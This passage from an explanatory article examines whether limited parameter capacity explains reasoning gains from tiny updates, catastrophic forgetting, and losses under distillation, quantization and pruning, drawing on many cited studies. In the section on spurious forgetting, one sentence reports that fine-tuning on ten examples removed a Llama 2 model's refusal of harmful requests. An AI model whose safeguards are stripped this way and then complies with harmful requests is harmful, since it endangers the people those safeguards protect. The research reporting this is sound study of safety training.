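|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 92.8% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All | 15 gigabytes | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from training the whole network, and training 196 achieved 87%. The size of the gain is less certain, because the scores for the untrained and fully trained networks come from another study, whose test conditions may have differed. The best-known claim, an improvement on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, is especially doubtful because the paper's own detailed results give 88.2% for this model before training, and 76.0% for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter *Qwen2.5* model.

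Supervised training did worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It scored 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning scored 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model imitate every detail of the sample solutions, including those irrelevant to the result, and that a tiny update can't store them all.

The 13 parameters hold 208 bits, enough for only 13 of the birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Training made three passes over 7,500 GSM8K problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied 90,000 bits, and the final update can hold at most a small fraction of them.

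### Why a small update does not mean a small skill

The 208 bits are an upper bound on the information needed to describe the improvement to somebody who already has the network's 7.6 billion frozen parameters and the fixed parts of TinyLoRA. If a network could already perform 1,000 different skills, selecting one would take only 10 bits, however many bits the skill itself occupied. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may similarly have already had the necessary knowledge and mainly needed a different style, such as writing longer solutions.

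The number of parameters an update needs also varies between networks. *Qwen2.5* models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as *Llama 3* models to reach the same performance. Within a family, larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. The test problems were the same, so these differences must come from the starting networks. Morris and colleagues mention that *Qwen*'s earlier training may have included similar problems.

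Further evidence comes from rewards that contain no information about the right answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigned random rewards to attempts at made-up arithmetic word problems. The study used two snapshots of *OLMo-2*, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One was from the end of its general training, and the other was from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data. The researchers trained both snapshots on the same attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

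With attempts written by the earlier snapshot, the later snapshot rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. The average gains were far smaller, at 4.5 percentage points for the later snapshot and 0.6 for the earlier one, so random rewards are not a reliable way to train a model. Identifying the best run requires a test with correct answers, but choosing one of 16 runs conveys at most 4 bits. That is too few to describe how to solve the problems, so most of what the best run needed must already have been in the network.

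The task instruction also supplied information. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Since the instruction also specified the answer format, part of the gain may have come from better formatting.

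Bounding the skill itself would require a different experiment, such as training smaller and smaller networks from scratch until none could solve the problems. The parameter count would then cover everything the frozen network contributes here, including its ability to read the question, but it would still be only an upper bound.

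## What limited capacity predicts about forgetting

Training a finished network on new material often makes it worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One explanation is that the network has run out of space, so the new material pushes out the old. The argument goes as follows:

1. A network can store only a limited number of bits.
2. This network already stores nearly that many.
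3. The new material cannot be worked out from what the network already stores.
4. Learning the new material must therefore displace something old.

In bits, the minimum loss is:

bits lost ≥ bits already stored + new bits − capacity

For example, at 2 bits per parameter, a network with 258 million parameters is full once it has stored the 516 million bits of facts about Allen-Zhu and Li's 10 million invented people. Facts about another million people would take about 52 million bits, so to learn them the network would have to lose as many bits about the others. A network with twice as many parameters wouldn't have to lose anything.

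The forced loss can't exceed the number of new bits, because the network can't start out holding more than its capacity. The forced loss also depends on the measured capacity. The same network's 16-bit file has 4.1 billion bits, so by the counting argument alone, the extra million people would fit easily. A training method that stored more bits per parameter would reduce the forced loss.

Premise 2 is false when a large network has trained on little data and still has room. Premise 3 is false when the new material follows from the old, as a person's working city follows from their employer in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. An update that draws out an existing ability also adds very little to store, as when training 13 parameters improved mathematical reasoning. All three premises hold for a tiny network that has trained on English until it is full and then has to learn Spanish.

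### Why a sequence of tasks can need more memory

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that a learner may need memory in proportion to the number of tasks even when one short rule would solve them all. Their learner works through the tasks in order. It can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but it can carry only a fixed number of bits to the next one. At the end, its error rate must be at most ε on every task. For some classes of rules, the memory must grow at least in proportion to:

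k · d · b / ε

Here *k* is the number of tasks, *d* is the VC dimension of the class and *b* is the number of bits in one example. Writing down any single rule from the class takes only on the order of *d* times *b* bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the learner needs the extra memory. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with ten slots each, and the examples reveal the one correct value for every slot, out of 10,000 possible values. A final task returns to one of the 1,000 and shows half of the wrong values for each of its slots. A rule that rejects only the wrong values in that one task fits all the data. Storing this rule takes about 143 bits, 10 to name the task and 133 for its ten correct values. But until the final task arrives, any of the 1,000 could come back, so the learner has to keep some information about all 10,000 slots.

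Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof about three people who pass messages in one direction. Alice runs the learner on the 1,000 tasks and sends its memory to Bob. Bob runs it on the final task and sends the updated memory to Charlie, who has to decide whether a given value is the correct one or one of the wrong ones Bob saw. If Alice's message is much shorter than 10,000 bits, it contains, on average, almost no information about the slot in Charlie's question. Bob then doesn't know the correct value, so he has to describe the thousands of wrong values he saw, which again takes on the order of 10,000 bits. The proof needs Charlie because Bob could also consult his own data, whereas the learner has to answer from its limited memory.

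The theorem covers classes of rules constructed for the proof, so it doesn't show that learning languages or arithmetic has this property. It also assumes that the learner goes through the tasks only once. If the learner can go through the whole sequence *c* times, Chen and colleagues have a method that works for any class of rules and needs only about (k/ε)^(2/c) times as much memory as a single task, ignoring logarithmic terms. With k = 1,000 tasks and an error rate ε of 1%, this factor is 100 for five passes and 10 for ten passes.

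*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) describes learning tasks in sequence as data compression in which each step has access only to the current task and the parameters left by the previous step. Replay, which mixes old examples into the training on new ones, loosens this restriction, and Chen and colleagues consider it the most promising practical approach. Replay doesn't add parameters to the network, so if forgetting persists even with good replay, insufficient capacity becomes a more likely cause.

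### English, then Spanish

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used replay in this way. They didn't need to keep the old training data, because a language model can generate text that resembles it. Before each new round of training, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate text. They then trained the model on the new material, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the generated text:

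total loss = loss on new material + λ × change in predictions on generated text

A higher λ protects the old abilities more strongly. The frozen copy provides extra memory during training, but the final network still has to hold both the old and the new material.

In a simple test, a network with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. It retained all four when trained with replay, so it had enough capacity for them all along.

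The main experiment used two networks with 6 million parameters each. One had trained on 20 tokens of English per parameter, and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. Both then trained on Spanish with replay. The first network improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and λ determined the tradeoff between the two.

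The shorter English text also exceeded the network's capacity, so exceeding capacity cannot by itself explain the difference. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the network can store at most 24 million bits, or 0.2 bits for each of the 120 million tokens in the shorter run. The shorter run had presumably not yet filled that capacity.

Long training might also make a network harder to change for reasons unrelated to capacity, and Marek and colleagues cite earlier work that found such an effect. But they also trained networks of the same size on mixtures of English and Spanish from the start. After long training, these networks also failed to reach a low loss on both languages. This is the best evidence that capacity was the limit, because these networks never had to learn one language after the other.

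Marek and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes that had reached the same loss on English and then trained to the same loss on Spanish. The larger networks forgot less English. This fits the capacity explanation, but larger networks also need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the networks differed in length of training as well as size. In a related experiment that trained networks on educational web pages and then on mathematics, larger networks also forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting much more than larger size did.

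Most of these experiments used networks with at most 46 million parameters. Only one used a billion-parameter model, a version of Llama 3.2, and it trained that model on code for designing computer chips. Replay almost eliminated the model's forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Such tests would probably not detect the loss of obscure facts, which a network short of capacity should forget first.

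### Forgetting with room to spare

Marek and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on mathematics, on top of a frozen network with 205 million parameters. The network learned less and forgot more than it did when all its parameters were trained. But the adapter caused this forgetting by changing the network's output, without displacing any stored information. The original parameters were unchanged, so removing the adapter would have restored what the network had forgotten.

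O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found severe forgetting after writing just 20 facts into a model with 4 billion parameters. The facts were invented, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. For each one, the researchers trained an adapter and merged it into the model before moving on to the next. When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

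Twenty sentences carry a few thousand bits, while 4 billion parameters can store about 8 billion bits at 2 bits each. Even a full model would have had to overwrite less than a millionth of its contents to store them. A shortage of space also doesn't explain why varied examples helped so much, since the facts were the same. In another experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by 38 percentage points, but using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

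After training with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three runs. But it still gave a plain statement of the fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. For example, if learning had shortened a statement's codelength from 60 bits to 20, it would now be about 32. Of the model's 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact it had learned later.

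This suggests that the later facts interfered with the earlier ones without erasing them, but the evidence is indirect. O'Neill and colleagues tracked only one statement per fact and did not show that the right answers could be recovered. Part of the remaining gain may also come from general practice with statements of this kind. Even with varied examples, the training also lowered the model's average score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. Storing a few thousand bits of new information could not have required so large a loss.

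Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed more directly that apparently forgotten facts can survive. They trained a network on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The facts about the new people contained about a fifth as much information as the old facts, so even a network with no spare capacity would have needed to lose at most about a fifth of the old facts to make room for the new ones.

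To check whether the network still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Even after all the training on new people, it answered 96% correctly. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the network must have kept their facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they argue that the network kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task. They found something similar with safety training. Training on ten examples reduced a Llama 2 model's resistance to harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals restored it to about 99%.

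### A shared shift and a slow erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied how a network can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a small transformer on facts about invented people, such as their hometowns. For each kind of fact, they split the possible answers into two halves, then gave one group of people answers from the first half and another group answers from the second. After the transformer had learned both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Its recall of facts about the first group collapsed, then partly recovered although those people never reappeared in training, and later slowly declined.

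Questions about anyone's hometown produce similar activity inside the network. When the new answers all come from one half, early training therefore shifts this activity in the same direction for every person, old or new, and makes answers from that half more likely. The differences between people remain, but the shift hides them. The network also rescales its activity to a fixed size, so a large shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with answers about them too, and further training reduces it.

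When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute the decline to changes that differ from fact to fact and accumulate during training. Unlike the shared shift, these changes do lasting damage. Similar facts can interfere with each other even when the network has room for both, so these changes don't necessarily mean the network is full.

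They found the same collapse in *OLMo 2*, a billion-parameter language model, when they trained it on new facts. The old facts partly came back by themselves when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but not when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, since the kind of product is a clue to the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the change to each parameter matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

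### Avoidable losses

A network can also lose information permanently without being short of space. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in language models to tokens that are rare or absent in the new training text. A model has an output vector for each token, which determines the token's probability. During training on Korean, for example, every step slightly lowers the probability of many English tokens that are never the right answer. The usual training algorithm, Adam, scales up small but consistent changes, so the vectors for these tokens move almost as far as if the training text had contained a lot of information about them.

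A constant in Adam's formula limits this effect. When Han and colleagues raised it for the output vectors alone, forgetting fell by 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The models learned the new material as well as before, so limited capacity cannot have made this part of the forgetting unavoidable. When Han and colleagues instead tried to repair the vectors after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

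Networks can lose stored facts even when they are given no new material. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained networks with 25 million three-valued parameters on a fixed set of invented people. The networks stored more and more facts, then lost most of them late in training as the learning rate fell. This loss did not occur when the learning rate stayed at its peak.

### A limit that resembles a full memory

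Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote new facts into language models with 4-bit parameters. Each stored value stands for a small interval of values, and their method moves a parameter only within its interval. Rounding the changed model to 4 bits therefore reproduces the original file exactly, and the new facts are stored in a separate file. The table shows how many invented facts a model with 1.7 billion parameters could recall when it learned them all together.

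| Facts in training | Share recalled | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 667 |
| 3,000 | 61.4% | 1,843 |
| 10,000 | 35.4% | 3,538 |
| 30,000 | 3.7% | 1,106 |
| 100,000 | 3.6% | 3,627 |

Guessing from a list of possible answers would get about 6.5% right, so at 30,000 facts the model had learned essentially nothing it could use. This failure doesn't seem to come from a lack of capacity, since at 10,000 facts the updates typically stored only 0.0006 to 0.003 bits per trainable parameter, roughly a thousandth of the usual capacity.

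Adding parameters did not help either. At 10,000 facts, the model recalled 44% with an update of rank 32 but only 13% with rank 128, which has four times as many trainable parameters. Using four wordings per fact and four times as much training raised recall at rank 64 to 92%, and the update then stored eight times as many bits in the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues conclude that training was the bottleneck. The function that keeps each parameter inside its interval is almost flat near the edges. At 10,000 facts, 78% of the values had reached the flat part, where training hardly changes them.

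The order of training caused further losses. The model recalled 61% of 3,000 facts when it learned them all at once, but only about a fifth as many when it learned them in successive batches. Replaying some of the earlier material raised this to about half. Limited capacity did not cause these further losses, since the same model could hold more of the facts when it learned them together.

### Telling displacement from lost access

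Counting the new bits a network learns is a useful first check on whether limited capacity explains its forgetting. A shortage of space cannot force a network to lose more bits than it learns, or to lose anything before it has learned something new. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the collapse was too early and too large for displacement to explain.

Recovering the old material shows that the network still stored it, as long as the recovery procedure doesn't supply the answers. Retraining on other people's facts meets this condition, as does training on unrelated material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that the latter could bring back concepts that researchers had tried to erase from small networks. This retraining mostly reversed the parameter changes from the attempted erasure.

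A failed recovery proves much less, because the right method may not have been tried. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private information in language models, warns that poor direct recall implies neither that a model has deleted the information nor that it still stores it intact. Even if the information is gone, the network may have had room to keep it, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiments.

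Researchers can test whether limited capacity forced a network to forget by training another network of the same size on the old and new material together. If it learns both, capacity did not force the forgetting. If it fails, the cause may still be poor training, so they should try more exposures and more varied wording before concluding that the network is full.

They also need to measure how well the network learns new material, because a full network that protects its old knowledge will learn less instead of forgetting more. With a high λ, Marek and colleagues' small, long-trained networks never reached the target loss on Spanish. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model with 8 billion parameters learned six batches of facts with replay. It kept at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch, but its initial recall of new batches fell from 76% to 38%.

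The clearest test of displacement would use invented biographies, whose information content is known. Researchers could fill networks to different fractions of their measured capacity and then add new people with replay. If displacement causes forgetting, the networks should lose nothing until they are full, and then lose about one old bit for every new bit they store. Marek and colleagues found roughly this pattern, but they inferred how full their networks were from model size and loss, without measuring the stored bits.

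## What limited capacity predicts about distillation, quantization and pruning

Nobody knows exactly how much a large network has stored, so it is hard to show that it forgot something because it was full. Compression offers another test because it directly reduces the available space. Distillation trains a smaller student network to imitate a larger teacher. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it at lower precision, and pruning removes some parameters or sets them to zero.

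### A teacher with 100 billion bits of facts

Suppose a teacher has stored 100 billion bits of arbitrary facts, and a developer distils it into a student with 7 billion parameters. The minimum loss depends on which limit applies:

| Limit on the student | Most it can hold | Least it must lose |
|---|---|---|
| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 112 billion bits | 0 |
| File size at 8 bits | 56 billion | 44 billion |
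| File size at 4 bits | 28 billion | 72 billion |
| Measured capacity of 3.6 bits | 25 billion | 75 billion |
| Measured capacity of 2 bits | 14 billion | 86 billion |

With 16-bit parameters, the counting argument alone doesn't show that the student must lose any information. At 2 bits per parameter, the student would keep 14% of the information, and keeping all of it would take 50 billion parameters. The predicted loss of 86 billion bits therefore applies only to students trained with current methods.

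Such a loss could be hard to notice. Suppose the 100 billion bits are 10 billion facts with about 1,000 possible answers each, and the nth most common fact is mentioned 1/n as often as the most common one. A student that stored only the most common facts would keep the top 1.4 billion. If facts were tested in proportion to how often they are mentioned, the student would still answer 92% of questions correctly.

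The student doesn't have to lose a skill that has a short description. Wei's multiplication network takes up about 10,300 bits, less than a millionth of the 14 billion that the student can hold. Adler and Shavit's bound would force a loss only if the teacher's skills depended on more arbitrary wiring than the student could store. However, even if a skill fits in the student, training may fail to find it.

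### Distillation scaling laws

In the usual form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next. This gives the student more information per token but does not increase how much it can store.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the student's loss, meaning its average codelength per token:

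student loss = teacher loss + difficulty of imitation × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through the teacher's own loss. A student with unlimited parameters and data would match its teacher.

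A stronger teacher is harder to imitate, so it can produce a worse student. For example, if a new teacher's loss is 0.10 lower but the student's loss exceeds the teacher's by 0.15 more than before, the student's loss rises by 0.05. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect, known as the capacity gap, in their experiments. They attribute it to a difference in learning capacity between teacher and student, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them.

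Lack of storage can't be the whole explanation, because the same student reached a lower loss with a weaker teacher. Better parameter values therefore exist for that student than the ones it learned from the stronger teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always matches distillation, given enough data or computation. With unlimited data, the two methods reach the same loss for a given student size, as long as the teacher is the best one for that student, as a limit on capacity would predict. Distillation can bring a small network close to its limit with less data or computation, but it doesn't raise the limit. If a developer wants only one student and would first have to train a teacher, ordinary training is the better use of the same computation.

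### Facts and reasoning in small students

If arbitrary facts take up most of a model's capacity, a small student model should lose facts before it loses reasoning. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and four smaller models trained on text written by R1. The models had to answer questions from the MuSiQue test from memory, and each question requires several facts.

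| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 73.3% | 17.0% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 65.6% | 13.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 64.4% | 2.7% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 46.7% | 0.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 88% as high as R1 on competition mathematics but 16% as high on MuSiQue. The larger drop on MuSiQue is as predicted, but the test exaggerates the difference. If a question requires three facts, a drop in recall from 55% to 30% per fact is enough to cut the share of correct answers from 17% to 2.7%.

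The students also began as Llama and Qwen models, so most of their facts came from that earlier training, not from R1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two larger students to their parameter counts, but the Llama and Qwen models had also trained on different text. The table therefore supports a link between size and recall but does not show what R1's students lost in distillation.

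He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, avoided these problems by keeping the student the same. They started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 60 billion with or without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They then gave every student the same final training in following instructions and reasoning. The figures are average scores.

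| Method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after final training | Recall after final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Standard distillation | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Switch distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% | 28.2% |

Standard distillation greatly improved reasoning but slightly reduced recall compared with ordinary training. Switch distillation, which He and colleagues designed, improved reasoning even more and reduced recall less, and after the final training it had the highest average for both. The student's size had therefore not forced it to give up facts to make space for better reasoning.

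He and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the teacher's uncertainty. The teacher was usually confident about the next step in a piece of mathematics but less so about the next word of ordinary text. Before the extra training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those it was least confident about. For the least confident facts, standard distillation reinforced the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training did. Switch distillation imitates the teacher only on the fifth of tokens where it is most confident, and uses ordinary training on the rest. When students trained from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

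A student that answers fewer questions may still store the facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialist subject reduced its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests asked about different facts, so this result is only suggestive, but it agrees with the evidence that networks can lose access to facts they still store.

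### A minimum width for students

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose a limit based on the student's width instead of its total number of bits. According to their theorem, superposition lets a student of width *d* represent at most this many of the teacher's features:

features ≤ d / ((1−α) · ln(1/(1−α)))

Here α is the average share of inputs on which a feature is inactive. The student keeps the most important features, and its loss is at least the total importance of the features it drops.

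They applied this to *Pythia-410M*, an open language model with a width of 1,024. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many rarely active features, they counted about 28,700 features, each inactive on about 99.2% of inputs. The formula gives about 27 features per dimension, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to represent them all. They distilled the model into five students with the same number of layers but different widths. The loss is each student's divergence from the teacher's predictions, in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

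| Student width | Parameters | Final loss | Share attributed to width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 | 55.6% |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 | 41.9% |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 | 20.1% |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 | 0.1% |

The widest student has the same design as the teacher, so copying the teacher's parameters would reduce its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come entirely from training, although Sarkar and Deka call it an architectural baseline. Each student trained on about 492 million tokens. For the widest student, that is 1.2 tokens per parameter, compared with a common rule of thumb of 20. Training the narrowest student for a third longer reduced its loss by another 2.8%, so its loss had not quite reached a floor either.

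Limited capacity probably explains part of the difference between the students, but the experiment can't show that width is the reason, because the narrower students also had far fewer parameters. A simple power law in width fitted the five losses about as well as the theory did, without using any measurements of features. A better test would compare narrow, deep students with wide, shallow ones that have the same number of parameters.

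The formula and the reported accuracy also have problems. If every feature is always active, there should be room for one feature per dimension, as the paper states, but the formula gives infinity. The abstract claims a median accuracy above 93% on small artificial networks, but the main text gives 93.9% as the mean absolute percentage error, which would mean that predictions were wrong on average by almost as much as the quantity they predicted. The main text also says the formula overestimates the losses, which a valid lower bound can never do. The correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses shows that the formula ranks students well, but this is a much weaker result than establishing a minimum loss.

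Six broad concepts, such as whether a text is in French, could still be read from the activity of even the narrowest student. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the students mainly lost fine-grained features, which would fit the idea that details are lost first. However, they did not test individual features or facts.

### Matching the training data to the student

A student's size may also affect which examples it can learn from. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had two larger models write solutions to about 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they trained students either on the solution that the student itself would have been most likely to write, or on the least likely one. After one pass over the data, the likely solutions gave better results on almost every test at every size. After five passes, the larger students did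 better with the unlikely ones:

| Student | Tests won by likely solutions | Tests won by unlikely solutions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Dang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. Training moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, but only in directions that the examples cover and the student's design allows. If an unlikely solution mostly requires changes outside those directions, the student can't learn much from it.

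This would be a real capacity limit, but the experiment doesn't show that the small language models had reached one. Even if each solution took 5,000 bits to store, 12,000 of them would take 60 million bits, or 2% of what 1.5 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits each. The students also came from different model families, and the one with 7 billion parameters had special training in mathematics, so earlier training could explain part of the pattern. The advice to choose easier solutions for weaker students doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

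### Quantization and heavily trained models

Rounding the parameters to 4 bits erased most of the facts stored in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, even though 4 bits per parameter would have been enough to hold them. The loss must therefore depend on more than the number of bits available.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, predicted that rounding would do more damage to heavily trained models. Their suggested reason was that a model packs more information into its parameters as it trains on more data, so an error of the same size destroys more. They trained hundreds of small models on up to 26 billion tokens and found that the increase in loss from rounding was roughly:

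extra loss ≈ C × (D/N)^γ × e^(−b/c)

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the precision after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the extra loss by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, more training data would make the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding would grow faster than the benefit of training.

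They treated a network trained at low precision from the start as having fewer parameters than it actually has. In their formula, this effective number approaches the real one as precision rises. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses a similar relationship.

Later work suggests that the amount of data was not the main cause of the damage. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured rounding errors throughout the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the error of the 3-billion-parameter *SmolLM3* stayed roughly constant over some 10 trillion tokens. It then rose sharply when the developers began lowering the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters.

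They confirmed this by training a 160-million-parameter model on budgets from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error was similar across budgets once the learning rate had fallen. They also repeated some of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, which had lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training. When they instead kept the rate constant until near the end, the error no longer grew with data for the 160-million-parameter model, and grew more slowly for a 70-million-parameter one. The smaller model saw more tokens per parameter, so a lack of spare capacity may still have contributed to its error.

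Higher learning rates reduced the rounding error, as did averaging the parameters of several versions of a model. In some cases, the model with less rounding error also had a lower loss before rounding. Two networks of the same size and similar quality can therefore have different rounding errors, so capacity doesn't fully determine the error.

The choice of which parameters to round also matters. Zhang and colleagues rounded the parameters of a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 3 bits, and it averaged 46.0% on three reasoning tests. Keeping 2% of the parameters at 16 bits, all in the feed-forward part of the last layer, raised the average to 52.6% and added only about 0.26 bits per parameter on average.

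### Whether quantization removes facts first

Rounding may damage reasoning more than recall, which is the opposite of what limited capacity would predict. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested rounded Qwen3 models on 14 benchmarks, sorted into recall, application of knowledge and reasoning. By their formula, going from 4 bits to 3 would reduce a score of 60% to about 53% on recall tests and about 50% on reasoning tests, after adjusting for guessing.

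At 2 bits, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at everything. In models with at least 4 billion, careful rounding preserved much of their recall, but their reasoning collapsed at every setting tested. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over the steps of a long argument, while recalling a fact takes only one step. If so, the models lose their reasoning because of these errors rather than limited capacity.

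This order is not well established. In Llama-3 models, Zhou and colleagues found that recall and reasoning were almost equally sensitive to precision. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the 70-billion-parameter Llama student to 3 bits with the same method, its AIME score fell from 65.6% to 46.7%. Its MuSiQue score fell further in relative terms, from 13.3% to 4.7%. Each MuSiQue question requires several facts, so small losses of recall also add up.

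When R1 itself was rounded much more heavily, to an average of 1.58 bits per parameter, it still scored 66.7% on AIME and 14.0% on MuSiQue. Its file then takes up about 1.06 trillion bits, slightly less than the 1.12 trillion of the 70-billion-parameter student at 16 bits per parameter, and the two models have nearly the same scores. This is consistent with a limit on total bits, but the models were trained so differently that the match may be a coincidence.

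### Pruning

Removing half of a network's parameters cuts the information its file can hold by slightly less than half, because the choice of which parameters to remove can carry up to one bit per original parameter. A network with 70 billion 16-bit parameters could therefore still hold 630 billion bits after losing half of them, with 560 billion in the remaining values and 70 billion in the choice of which to remove. As with quantization, the counting argument doesn't rule out a good pruned network, but the pruning method still has to find it.

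Zhang and colleagues pruned the 70-billion-parameter Llama student by different amounts, without retraining it:

| Parameters removed | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 13.0% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 14.0% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Removing 40% of the parameters cut recall by more than half but lowered the AIME score by only a tenth. This fits the prediction that a pruned model loses facts before skills, but each figure comes from a single run, and the order was less clear at 50%. On two easier reasoning tests, the model held up until more than 60% of the parameters were gone. The amount of pruning at which reasoning fails therefore depends on how hard the test is, so there is no single order in which a pruned model loses facts and skills.

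The effect of pruning can depend heavily on which parameters are removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, if they contributed little to a chosen language test. The models then reproduced much less of their training text word for word, while their performance on that test stayed about the same or improved. Removing heads at random also reduced this copying, but it made the models much worse at predicting language. In one test, *GPT-2-XL*'s accuracy fell from 61% to 20%.

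A pruned model can sometimes make up for lost ability by writing more intermediate steps. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost only 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K's school problems, but its average reasoning length rose from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, it lost 14 points, and the share of attempts that reached the length limit rose by 13 points, so the model may have been able to solve some of the problems it missed with a longer limit.

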